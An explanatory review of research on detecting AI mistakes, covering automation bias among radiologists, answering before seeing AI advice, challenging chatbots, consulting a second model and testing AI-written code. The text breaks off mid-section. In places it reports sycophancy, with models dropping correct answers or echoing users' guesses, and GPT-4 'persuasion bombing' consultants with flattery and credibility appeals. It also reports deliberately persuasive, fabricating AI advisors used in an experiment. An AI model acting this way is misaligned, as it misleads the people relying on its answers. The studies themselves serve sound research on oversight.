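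People can read a text aloud and still miss its faults. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists who used an AI tool to turn news articles into short videos over 14 weeks. Their editor traced 11 of 15 major problems and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI. The students had performed these lines on camera, including "a little bird told me", a strange way to attribute a news story. When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, a typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Most of the problems concerned tone, length and clarity, so the study is better evidence about weak writing than about false facts.

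### Having something to compare the answer with

The people who caught more errors in Liu and colleagues' experiment often had some idea of what they wanted before they used the chatbot's answer, such as an outline for the article or a sense of what they would like to do on the trip. In the ranking task, one participant first built up an understanding of conditions on the moon. Expectations like these help the reader notice when an answer doesn't fit. Someone who knows that the moon has no air will be surprised to see matches near the top of a survival list, while someone who reads the list first may just look for reasons why it makes sense.

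An AI draft can make it harder to form that expectation. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), many people writing essays with AI suggestions stopped asking what they thought about the topic and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. They spent about 250 seconds on the essay, compared with 269 for people writing without AI, so the AI changed what they thought about more than how long they worked.

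Do and colleagues found something similar when a cooking video displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder" and both AI drafts left it out. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote their own description included the baking powder, compared with five of the eight who edited the good draft and one of the six who edited the rough draft. The groups were small, so the difference between writing from scratch and editing the good draft could be due to chance, but the larger difference between writing from scratch and editing the rough draft is much harder to attribute to chance. The rough draft needed a lot of repair, which may have taken people's attention away from the video.

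Still, an expectation helps only if people check the text against it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The participants were well placed to judge accounts of their own opinions, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs. Many of the others may have been accurate enough, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors.

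Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, planted errors in AI suggestions and tested whether people would check them more carefully if they had to explain their decisions. Students in a data science course spent 20 minutes writing a research proposal, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The others cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted a possible result, or suggested a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned students either to accept or reject each suggestion without explanation, or to give a written reason for each decision. The comparison between these two groups covered 129 students.

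Even though they had just written the proposals themselves, students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to justify their choices accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones. They mostly became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not more suspicious of everything. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a detection and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.5 to about 1.3, while the threshold (c) falls only from about 0.6 to 0.4.

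Tao and colleagues assigned students at random, so their experiment is much stronger evidence than the patterns in Liu and colleagues' logs. It is evidence that having to give a reason helps, but it can't show whether having an expectation helps, because everyone had written a proposal first. Tao and colleagues also found that many of the written reasons were superficial and that some students lacked the knowledge to judge a suggestion, which may be why they still accepted four in 10 of the flawed ones.

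Knowledge could also explain much of the difference between people in the other studies. The student journalists in Wang and colleagues' newsroom produced fewer faulty scripts as they learned to predict what the tool would suggest and to apply professional standards, but they were also getting practice at making videos. To separate the effect of the habit from that of knowledge, researchers have to compare people with similar knowledge, only some of whom work out an answer before seeing the AI's.

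## Does working out your own answer first help?

A person who works out an answer independently can compare it with the AI's. If the two match, she has some reason to trust the AI's answer. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and she knows which question to recheck. Most of the useful evidence on this habit comes from medicine, where researchers have varied whether doctors see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

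### How disagreement exposes an error

Suppose an AI answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A doctor who answers the same questions alone gets 80% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 36 of its 180 right ones. If she has time to re-examine only 52 answers, she should choose the 52 she disagrees with, because they contain 16 errors and a random 52 would contain about five.

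The general formula is:

share of disagreements that are AI errors = wp ÷ [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

Here w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and p is the person's accuracy when working alone. If she is only guessing, p is 0.5 and the formula gives w. The AI answers she disagrees with are then no more likely to be wrong than any others, so answering first can't help her. The AI's accuracy also matters. If it is wrong only once in 100 answers, just 4% of the doctor's disagreements are AI errors, and the rest are her own mistakes.

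She also has to decide what to do when she disagrees with the AI. If she always keeps her own answer, she catches 16 of the 20 errors but raises 36 false alarms, and her accuracy stays at 80%, below the AI's 90%. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she catches none of the errors. To benefit, she has to go back to the evidence, for example by looking at the X-ray again. Even then, she'll miss any mistake that she and the AI both made.

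### How far a wrong suggestion can sway a doctor

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Automation Bias in Mammography* that specialists can do badly when they see the machine's answer straight away. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

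| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly, while a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. More experienced radiologists were also less swayed by suggested categories that were too high. On the researchers' measure of this effect, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

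Everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them, not just from wrong ones misleading them. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar results in pathology and in chest radiography, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

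An AI's answer may also change what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI missed cancers, the median reader's detection rate for them fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. This is a good reason to study the image before seeing the AI's answer, since a reassuring answer may keep someone from gathering the evidence against it.

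In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases. ChatGPT wrote the cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was either about right or off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random.

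Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate but 45.3% with a misleading one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years did about equally well with both, choosing correctly in 90.7% of cases with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a misleading one.

The senior residents had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, and they probably formed their own view from the report and could compare it with the AI's estimate. But the researchers didn't ask anyone for an answer before showing the estimate, so this is evidence about training, not about the habit of answering first. Answering first might not have helped the junior residents anyway, since they put only 57.3% of cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the estimate was sound.

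Experience doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. *AISIM*, a test of an AI tool for diagnosis, looked at cases in which the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong. The odds that a participant would give one of the AI's diagnoses were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it, with no reliable difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and qualified radiologists. The estimates for each group were imprecise, though, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

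### Reading before the AI or alongside it

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's with others who didn't. The 19 participants, all from the pet healthcare company Mars, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start. The other eight recorded a full set of diagnoses, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The researchers balanced the groups for experience but don't say that they assigned people at random.

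The AI marked a finding as present or absent, so a radiologist who disagreed with a wrong mark had caught an error, and one who disagreed with a right mark had raised a false alarm. For findings on which experts usually agree, the results give these rates:

| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 62% | 66% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 6% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |
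| Criterion, c | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The radiologists who answered first caught slightly more errors, but they also rejected more correct advice. They seem to have become more willing to disagree with the AI without getting better at telling when it was wrong. With so few participants, even the difference in errors caught could be due to chance.

The radiologists who diagnosed first should have looked again wherever the AI disagreed with them, but they rarely acted on these disagreements. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. Many spent little time on the AI's opinion once it appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a diagnosis they have just finished. These radiologists said the AI was useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Ignoring the AI was probably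 a mistake on average, because it was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists on about 90%.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 customised to discuss diagnoses. One group used the AI from the start. The other first worked out their answers with ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave those answers to the AI, read its response and decided whether to change anything.

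Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but for the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers didn't report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong, so answering first could have helped in those cases without improving the average. After consulting the AI, the answer-first group's scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

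The trial also showed that an AI's answer can be less independent when it has seen the user's answer first. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor who pastes in her own diagnosis and gets it back may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. It is safer to get the AI's answer before sharing one's own.

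The source of the first opinion may matter as well as its timing. In some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested replacing the first radiologist with an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women and the second readers didn't correct enough of those errors. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

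### When the AI argues back

Working out an answer first doesn't help if the person gives it up as soon as the AI disagrees. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported four experiments on how often this happens. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. For one question, they had to decide which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

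The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's initial answer. The researchers instructed the AI advisors to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation |
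|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5; participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | As in experiment 1, but without the right answers | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5 in conversation or a one-line hint, with or without the right answers; the final advice was always wrong | Conversation with right answers: helpful 67%, unhelpful 21%. Without: 38% and 48%. Hint with right answers: 25% and 6%. Without: 19% and 16% |
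| 4 | 386 adults, 263 of whom received advice | GPT-5 or another participant as advisor, with the right answers given | GPT-5: helpful 90%, mixed 55%. Human: helpful 51%, mixed 45% |

In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the AI's influence doesn't account for all of the switching. The third experiment was a harder test of that influence, because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Among those who never learned the right answers, the chatbot still persuaded 38–48% to give up their correct answer, while a one-line hint naming the wrong answer persuaded only 16–19%. People are evidently much more likely to abandon a first answer when they are given an argument against it than when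 they are simply told a different one.

Confidence made people harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that people who had the right answer would give in to an AI 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. But people weren't good at choosing when to resist. In conversations where the AI disagreed with them and its track record couldn't reveal whether it was right, they resisted 29% of its false arguments and 19% of its true ones. If resisting a false argument counts as a detection and resisting a true one as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.3.

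Everyone in these experiments answered first, so the results can't show how much a first answer helps. People might have followed the AI even more often without one. The AI was also trying to mislead them, which ordinary assistants don't usually do. The first answers were quick, intuitive judgements. Someone who had calculated how tall Mount Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball would have had a number to check the AI's argument against.

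### When the first answer would be "I don't know"

People working on their own can also conclude that they don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to an AI almost eliminated this response. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details rarely described online so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

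In one experiment with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. Three other experiments measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered about 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for people who had it. The AI group got fewer right despite attempting more questions, so the AI must have led some people to abandon answers that would have been correct. In the experiment that measured confidence, again with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

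In one experiment, paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. Accuracy with the AI rose from 11% to 16%, and people asked for its advice less often. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who had the same payments but no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether answering first would have protected people. Writing down "I don't know" might at least remind someone that the AI's reply is their only evidence. The AI also did far worse on these questions than it usually does. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently with an AI that is usually right, and following such an AI would often be sensible.

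### A guess, a written answer or the full work

"Answer first" can mean making a private guess, committing to an answer in writing, or working through the whole problem. A radiologist might glance at a scan and think it looks benign, record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or work through the full case with measurements and reference books. These habits take different amounts of effort, and the evidence for each is different.

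A private guess takes seconds, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to make one. The best support comes from Liu and colleagues' logs, where some of the people who accepted fewer errors had an outline in mind before using the chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes forming hypotheses before consulting the AI as part of well-judged reliance, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing. A private guess is also easy to revise without noticing, so someone who reads a confident reply may believe she had thought the same all along.

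Writing down an answer first prevents that, and some tools require it by hiding the AI's answer until the person has entered her own. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues describe three earlier experiments in which lay people recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. In one, participants relied less on wrong advice. In another, their overall predictions improved slightly, and in the third, the order made no detectable difference. Answering first need not add much time, since the veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image whether or not they did so.

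Rejecting good advice may be the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could change their answers after seeing an AI's. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while the AI misled them 1.7% of the times they had started out right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who overrode an AI's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Neither result shows that writing down an answer first made people reject advice, but both show why a habit that makes people disagree with the AI more often can lower their accuracy when the AI is usually right.

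Working out the full answer first gives a person both an answer and reasons to compare with the AI's. Everett and colleagues ran the closest trial to a randomised test of this habit and found no overall advantage. Physicians who did the work first took an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who used the AI from the start. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half. The extra time would be greater for most users, because both groups in the trial had to write out full answers, while someone who would otherwise have accepted the AI's answer has to do the entire task herself.

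Working without the AI's answer also means losing its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw an AI's two most likely answers with people who worked through parts of each problem without seeing any of its answers. On questions the AI had got right, people who saw its answers were 25 percentage points more accurate. On questions it had got wrong, the two groups' accuracy didn't differ reliably.

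Having a second person redo the work takes even more work. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, with two readings of each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44% less reading work. The trial shows that repeating all the work isn't always the best use of an expert's time, but because it compared whole screening programmes, it doesn't show whether radiologists should look at a mammogram before seeing the AI's opinion.

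People could save time by making a quick first judgement on every question and working out a full answer only where that judgement conflicts with the AI's. If her quick judgements were right 80% of the time, the doctor in the opening example would work through 52 questions in full instead of 200 and could still find up to 16 of the 20 errors. None of these experiments tested this approach.

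## Does questioning the AI, or asking a second one, expose its errors?

A user can challenge an AI by typing "Are you sure?" and seeing whether the answer changes. This takes a few seconds and, unlike working out the answer first, requires no knowledge of the subject. But a changed answer is evidence of a mistake only if the AI changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right. After a challenge, it changes 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which comes to eight of each. An answer that changes therefore has a 50% chance of having been wrong, compared with 20% before the challenge. Of the 84 answers that stay the same, 12 are wrong, or 14%, so it is only slightly reassuring when the AI stands firm. The general rule is:

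odds that a changed answer was wrong = odds before the challenge × (share of wrong answers that change ÷ share of right answers that change)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4, and multiplying them by the ratio of 4 makes them even. If the AI also changed 40% of its right answers, the ratio would be 1 and a change would not be evidence either way. If it changed right answers more often than wrong ones, a change would be a reason to trust the first answer more.

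### Challenges that add no information

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four AI models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, each with one right answer. They replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first (of 200) | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
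| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro abandoned two of its 169 right answers and corrected seven of its 31 wrong ones. A changed answer was therefore good evidence of a mistake, but the other 24 wrong answers went uncorrected.

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected only six of its 67 wrong ones. Always taking its second answer would have halved a user's accuracy. Saadat and Nemzer didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so their results don't show exactly how often the first answer was wrong when the model changed it.

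The wording of the challenge also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its answers when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 93 right ones when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did better when told it was wrong than when asked if it was sure. Few users know how their AI reacts to a particular phrase, and the next version may react differently.

Asking the AI to rate its confidence as a number may work better. Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models how confident they were in their first answers, from 1 to 100. They added that number to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is possible only if its confidence averaged at least 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's total implies a gap of at least 24 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, but it would have scored 13,800 by giving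 100 every time, so its total shows little about whether its confidence fell when it was wrong. On a different set of questions, Shi and colleagues found that a randomly chosen right answer from Claude Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

On short factual questions, a vague challenge can lose many more right answers than it gains. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right. When the next message said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model gave up 71 right answers and corrected 12 wrong ones. When the message asked it to answer again but change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it corrected none of its wrong answers.

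Tran then told the model to decline to answer if it wasn't confident. This didn't correct any of the 81 wrong answers either, but it helped separate them from the right ones. The model declined to answer 94% of the questions it had twice got wrong and 62% of those it had twice got right. It still gave about five wrong answers and 43 right ones, so about nine in 10 of its remaining answers were right. However, it withheld most of its right answers, and the models Tran tested are far less capable than the leading chatbots.

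### Whether the AI does the work again

Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*). Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, so Huang and Zhang compared each conversation containing a challenge with an otherwise identical one without it.

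They gave six of the models arithmetic problems that involved updating two running totals over many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies showed fresh numerical working, compared with 70–91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of those reworked replies, 85–94% ended with the right answer. When the user expressed mild doubt, the model was 65 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

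Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing new working. When a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the model gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. So a reply that redoes the calculation is better evidence than one that apologises and offers a different number. Users could ask for the working, though Huang and Zhang didn't test this.

New working can still be wrong. In another test, Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a worked solution with a mistake in one round. When challenged, the model was less likely to give up the resulting wrong answer than when it had been given the same answer without the working.

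### Challenges that suggest an answer

Many people challenge an AI by proposing an alternative, as in "Wasn't it 1912?" In Tran's experiment, the proposed answer largely determined the reply. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 65 of its 81 wrong answers when the user disputed them and supplied the right one, but it also abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers when the user simply stated a plausible wrong one. If an AI agrees with a date the user suggested, it may only be repeating the user's guess.

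Stronger models can do this too, at least on moral questions. Huang and Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether someone was wrong to pour water on an open wound to clean it. The model called it acceptable all 21 times, but when a user said fairly confidently that it was wrong, the model agreed.

A bad argument from the user can make an AI abandon a right answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them arguments for a wrong option. Depending on the model, they gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 giving up 23.4%. On average, a ten-sentence argument was hardly more persuasive than a single sentence. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. They also challenged only right answers, so the results don't show how often a good argument would correct a wrong one.

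Tran's results suggest that a challenge is most useful when it includes the right evidence. Tran took questions that four models had got wrong twice and added one sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected 90 of 111 answers when the sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made one model give up as many as 70% of its right answers. The user therefore has to find a passage that contains the answer, and may no longer need the AI's opinion once she has found it.

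### What questioning does to the user

An AI that refuses to back down can be as unhelpful as one that gives in. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and studied what happened when the consultants questioned the AI's recommendation.

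When a consultant challenged it, GPT-4 first responded with more statistics in favour of its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be open, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments, including appeals to its own credibility. Some replies admitted errors but described them as minor. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing". Some of Liu and colleagues' participants similarly doubted a ranking until the chatbot persuaded them to accept it.

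Walsh says 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output. In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) says the research involved 244 consultants. Both figures could be right if 72 of the 244 challenged the AI, but neither writer says so.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the business task had a correct answer. Without a correct answer, it is hard to tell when the AI should have backed down. The study is better evidence of how an older model argued than of how many errors people miss after questioning a current one.

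In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-option questions each, all with known answers, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. For each person, the AI's original guess was right on three of the four questions.

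The probability participants assigned to the AI's guess rose from 53% to 81% on average. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI's original guesses were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them.

Of the 192 wrong guesses, participants ended up with the right answer 72 times, or 38%. Tossing a coin would have got half right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from the information it gave, or did both. By that count, skilful questioning exposed about one wrong guess in five.

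The researchers had suggested that participants ask the AI for relevant facts before asking for an answer, ask for its detailed reasoning, or put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions. If the AI answers "true" to two incompatible statements, at least one answer is wrong, and the user can see this without knowing the subject. But everyone received the same suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

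Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants moved less towards the AI's guess and were more often right when the guess was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that second comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave for their final answers were slightly less accurate than the others'.

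Questioning the AI for longer doesn't necessarily help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they sent the AI more than one message. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the result doesn't show that the extra messages caused the mistakes.

### Starting a new chat

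An AI's previous answer influences its next one, even if nobody challenges the first. Huang and Zhang asked models moral questions, put an answer the model seldom gave into the conversation, and then asked again. The models switched away from that answer only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the conversation, and only about 40% as often if the conversation also contained reasons for the answer. Asking the same question in a new chat therefore gives a more independent second answer.

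A user can check for uncertainty by asking the same question several times in new chats, without pressuring the AI to agree. If the answers differ, the AI may be close to guessing. Huang and Zhang found that challenges had an effect nearly 40 percentage points larger on such questions than on questions the model always answered the same way. Saadat and Nemzer cite a 2022 study by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues in which taking the most common of several answers improved accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions.

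Repeating the question won't expose a mistake the AI makes consistently. In Tran's main test, a new chat corrected none of the 81 persistent errors. Tran set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, which made it likely to repeat itself. Consumer chatbots usually add some randomness, so their answers vary more, but a falsehood the model learned in training may still appear every time.

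### Asking a second AI

A different AI may not make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If the second AI also gets 60% of the first AI's missed questions wrong, both will be wrong on 6%. The table assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
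|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| First AI's errors that a disagreement reveals | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong when both agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When two AIs share some errors, a disagreement is still a good reason to look again, because the first AI is wrong half the time they disagree. Agreement is much less reassuring, because it lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 6.5%. In practice, two AIs sometimes give different wrong answers, which would reveal more errors. Asking a coding agent to check its own code carries the same risk, because whatever caused the mistake may also affect the review.

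Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap in practice, using 3,957 questions that involved tasks such as fact-checking, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The correlation between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed together. The correlation in the table's example with shared errors is 0.56. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41.

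People's judgements added more than a second model did. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either source had it, pairing people with a model would give 78–79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two models together. These are upper limits, since in practice nobody knows which source to believe. Each human answer was also the most common one from a group of three people, so a single user might add less.

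Much of this advantage was missing when people worked with an AI's help. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the problem into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was wrong (three suggested answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
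| Right when Gemini was wrong (smaller parts) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the model was right, people who had its help did better than those who didn't, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. They moved towards the model's answers whether these were right or wrong. Seeing several options did little to prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time.

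The researchers treat this comparison as observational, so it doesn't establish that the assistance caused the drop. The assistants also worked without web search, while the models they were compared with could search on two of the eight question sets. This may partly explain why accuracy on one fact-checking set was 26 points lower with Sonnet's three suggestions. In each case, the researchers counted errors made by the same model that was helping, so the results are better evidence about letting an AI help check its own answers than about using a different one.

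Telling an AI to think differently doesn't reliably make its errors more independent of people's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to argue against people's reasoning, question their own reasoning or use different information. The aim was to get models that tended to be right where people were wrong, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task produced that pattern.

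It is probably better to give a second AI the original question without the first one's answer. An AI that sees an earlier answer may just repeat it, as Everett and colleagues found with doctors' diagnoses. Similarly, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that every model they tested gave up some right answers after reading an argument for a wrong one. Once the second AI has answered independently, the user can compare the two replies and ask each AI for evidence where they differ.

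## Which tests and code checks find errors in AI-written programs?

People can run programs, unlike most AI outputs, so a programmer can test the code without relying on how it reads or on another AI's opinion. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another, and it can pass every test supplied with it and still contain a mistake, called a silent defect.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers find silent defects in code written by a coding agent, an AI that edits the files itself. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks, such as merging class timetables or adding up members' bills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, it failed the supplied tests and a comment pointed out the problem.

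Participants' code had to pass the supplied tests before they could hand it in. The researchers told them these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They readily spotted the mistakes that made a test fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

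### The billing example

In one task, the agent wrote a program to calculate what each member owed. Approved charges should add to the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should not count. The program ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges.

| Input | Correct total | Program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A charge of 100 and a cancelled charge of 40 | 100 | 100 |
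| A charge of 100 and a refund of 100 | 0 | 100 |

Rerunning the example that came with the task doesn't reveal the error, because the program handles that example correctly. A program with the error also passes the second test in the table, even though that test covers a real requirement. Only the third test is a diagnostic check for this error, meaning that its result depends on whether the error is present.

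As with challenges to an AI's answer, a test result is evidence about an error only if the error makes that result more or less likely. A correct program and the defective one would both pass the first two tests, so passing them, or 50 more like them, is no evidence either way. The defective program can't pass the third test, so a pass rules out this defect but not others. For example, a program that wrongly subtracted cancelled charges as well as refunds would still give 0 and pass.

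A programmer can also find the mistake by reading the code and asking what it does with a refund. Either way, she has to consider that refunds might go wrong.

### Where the checking failed

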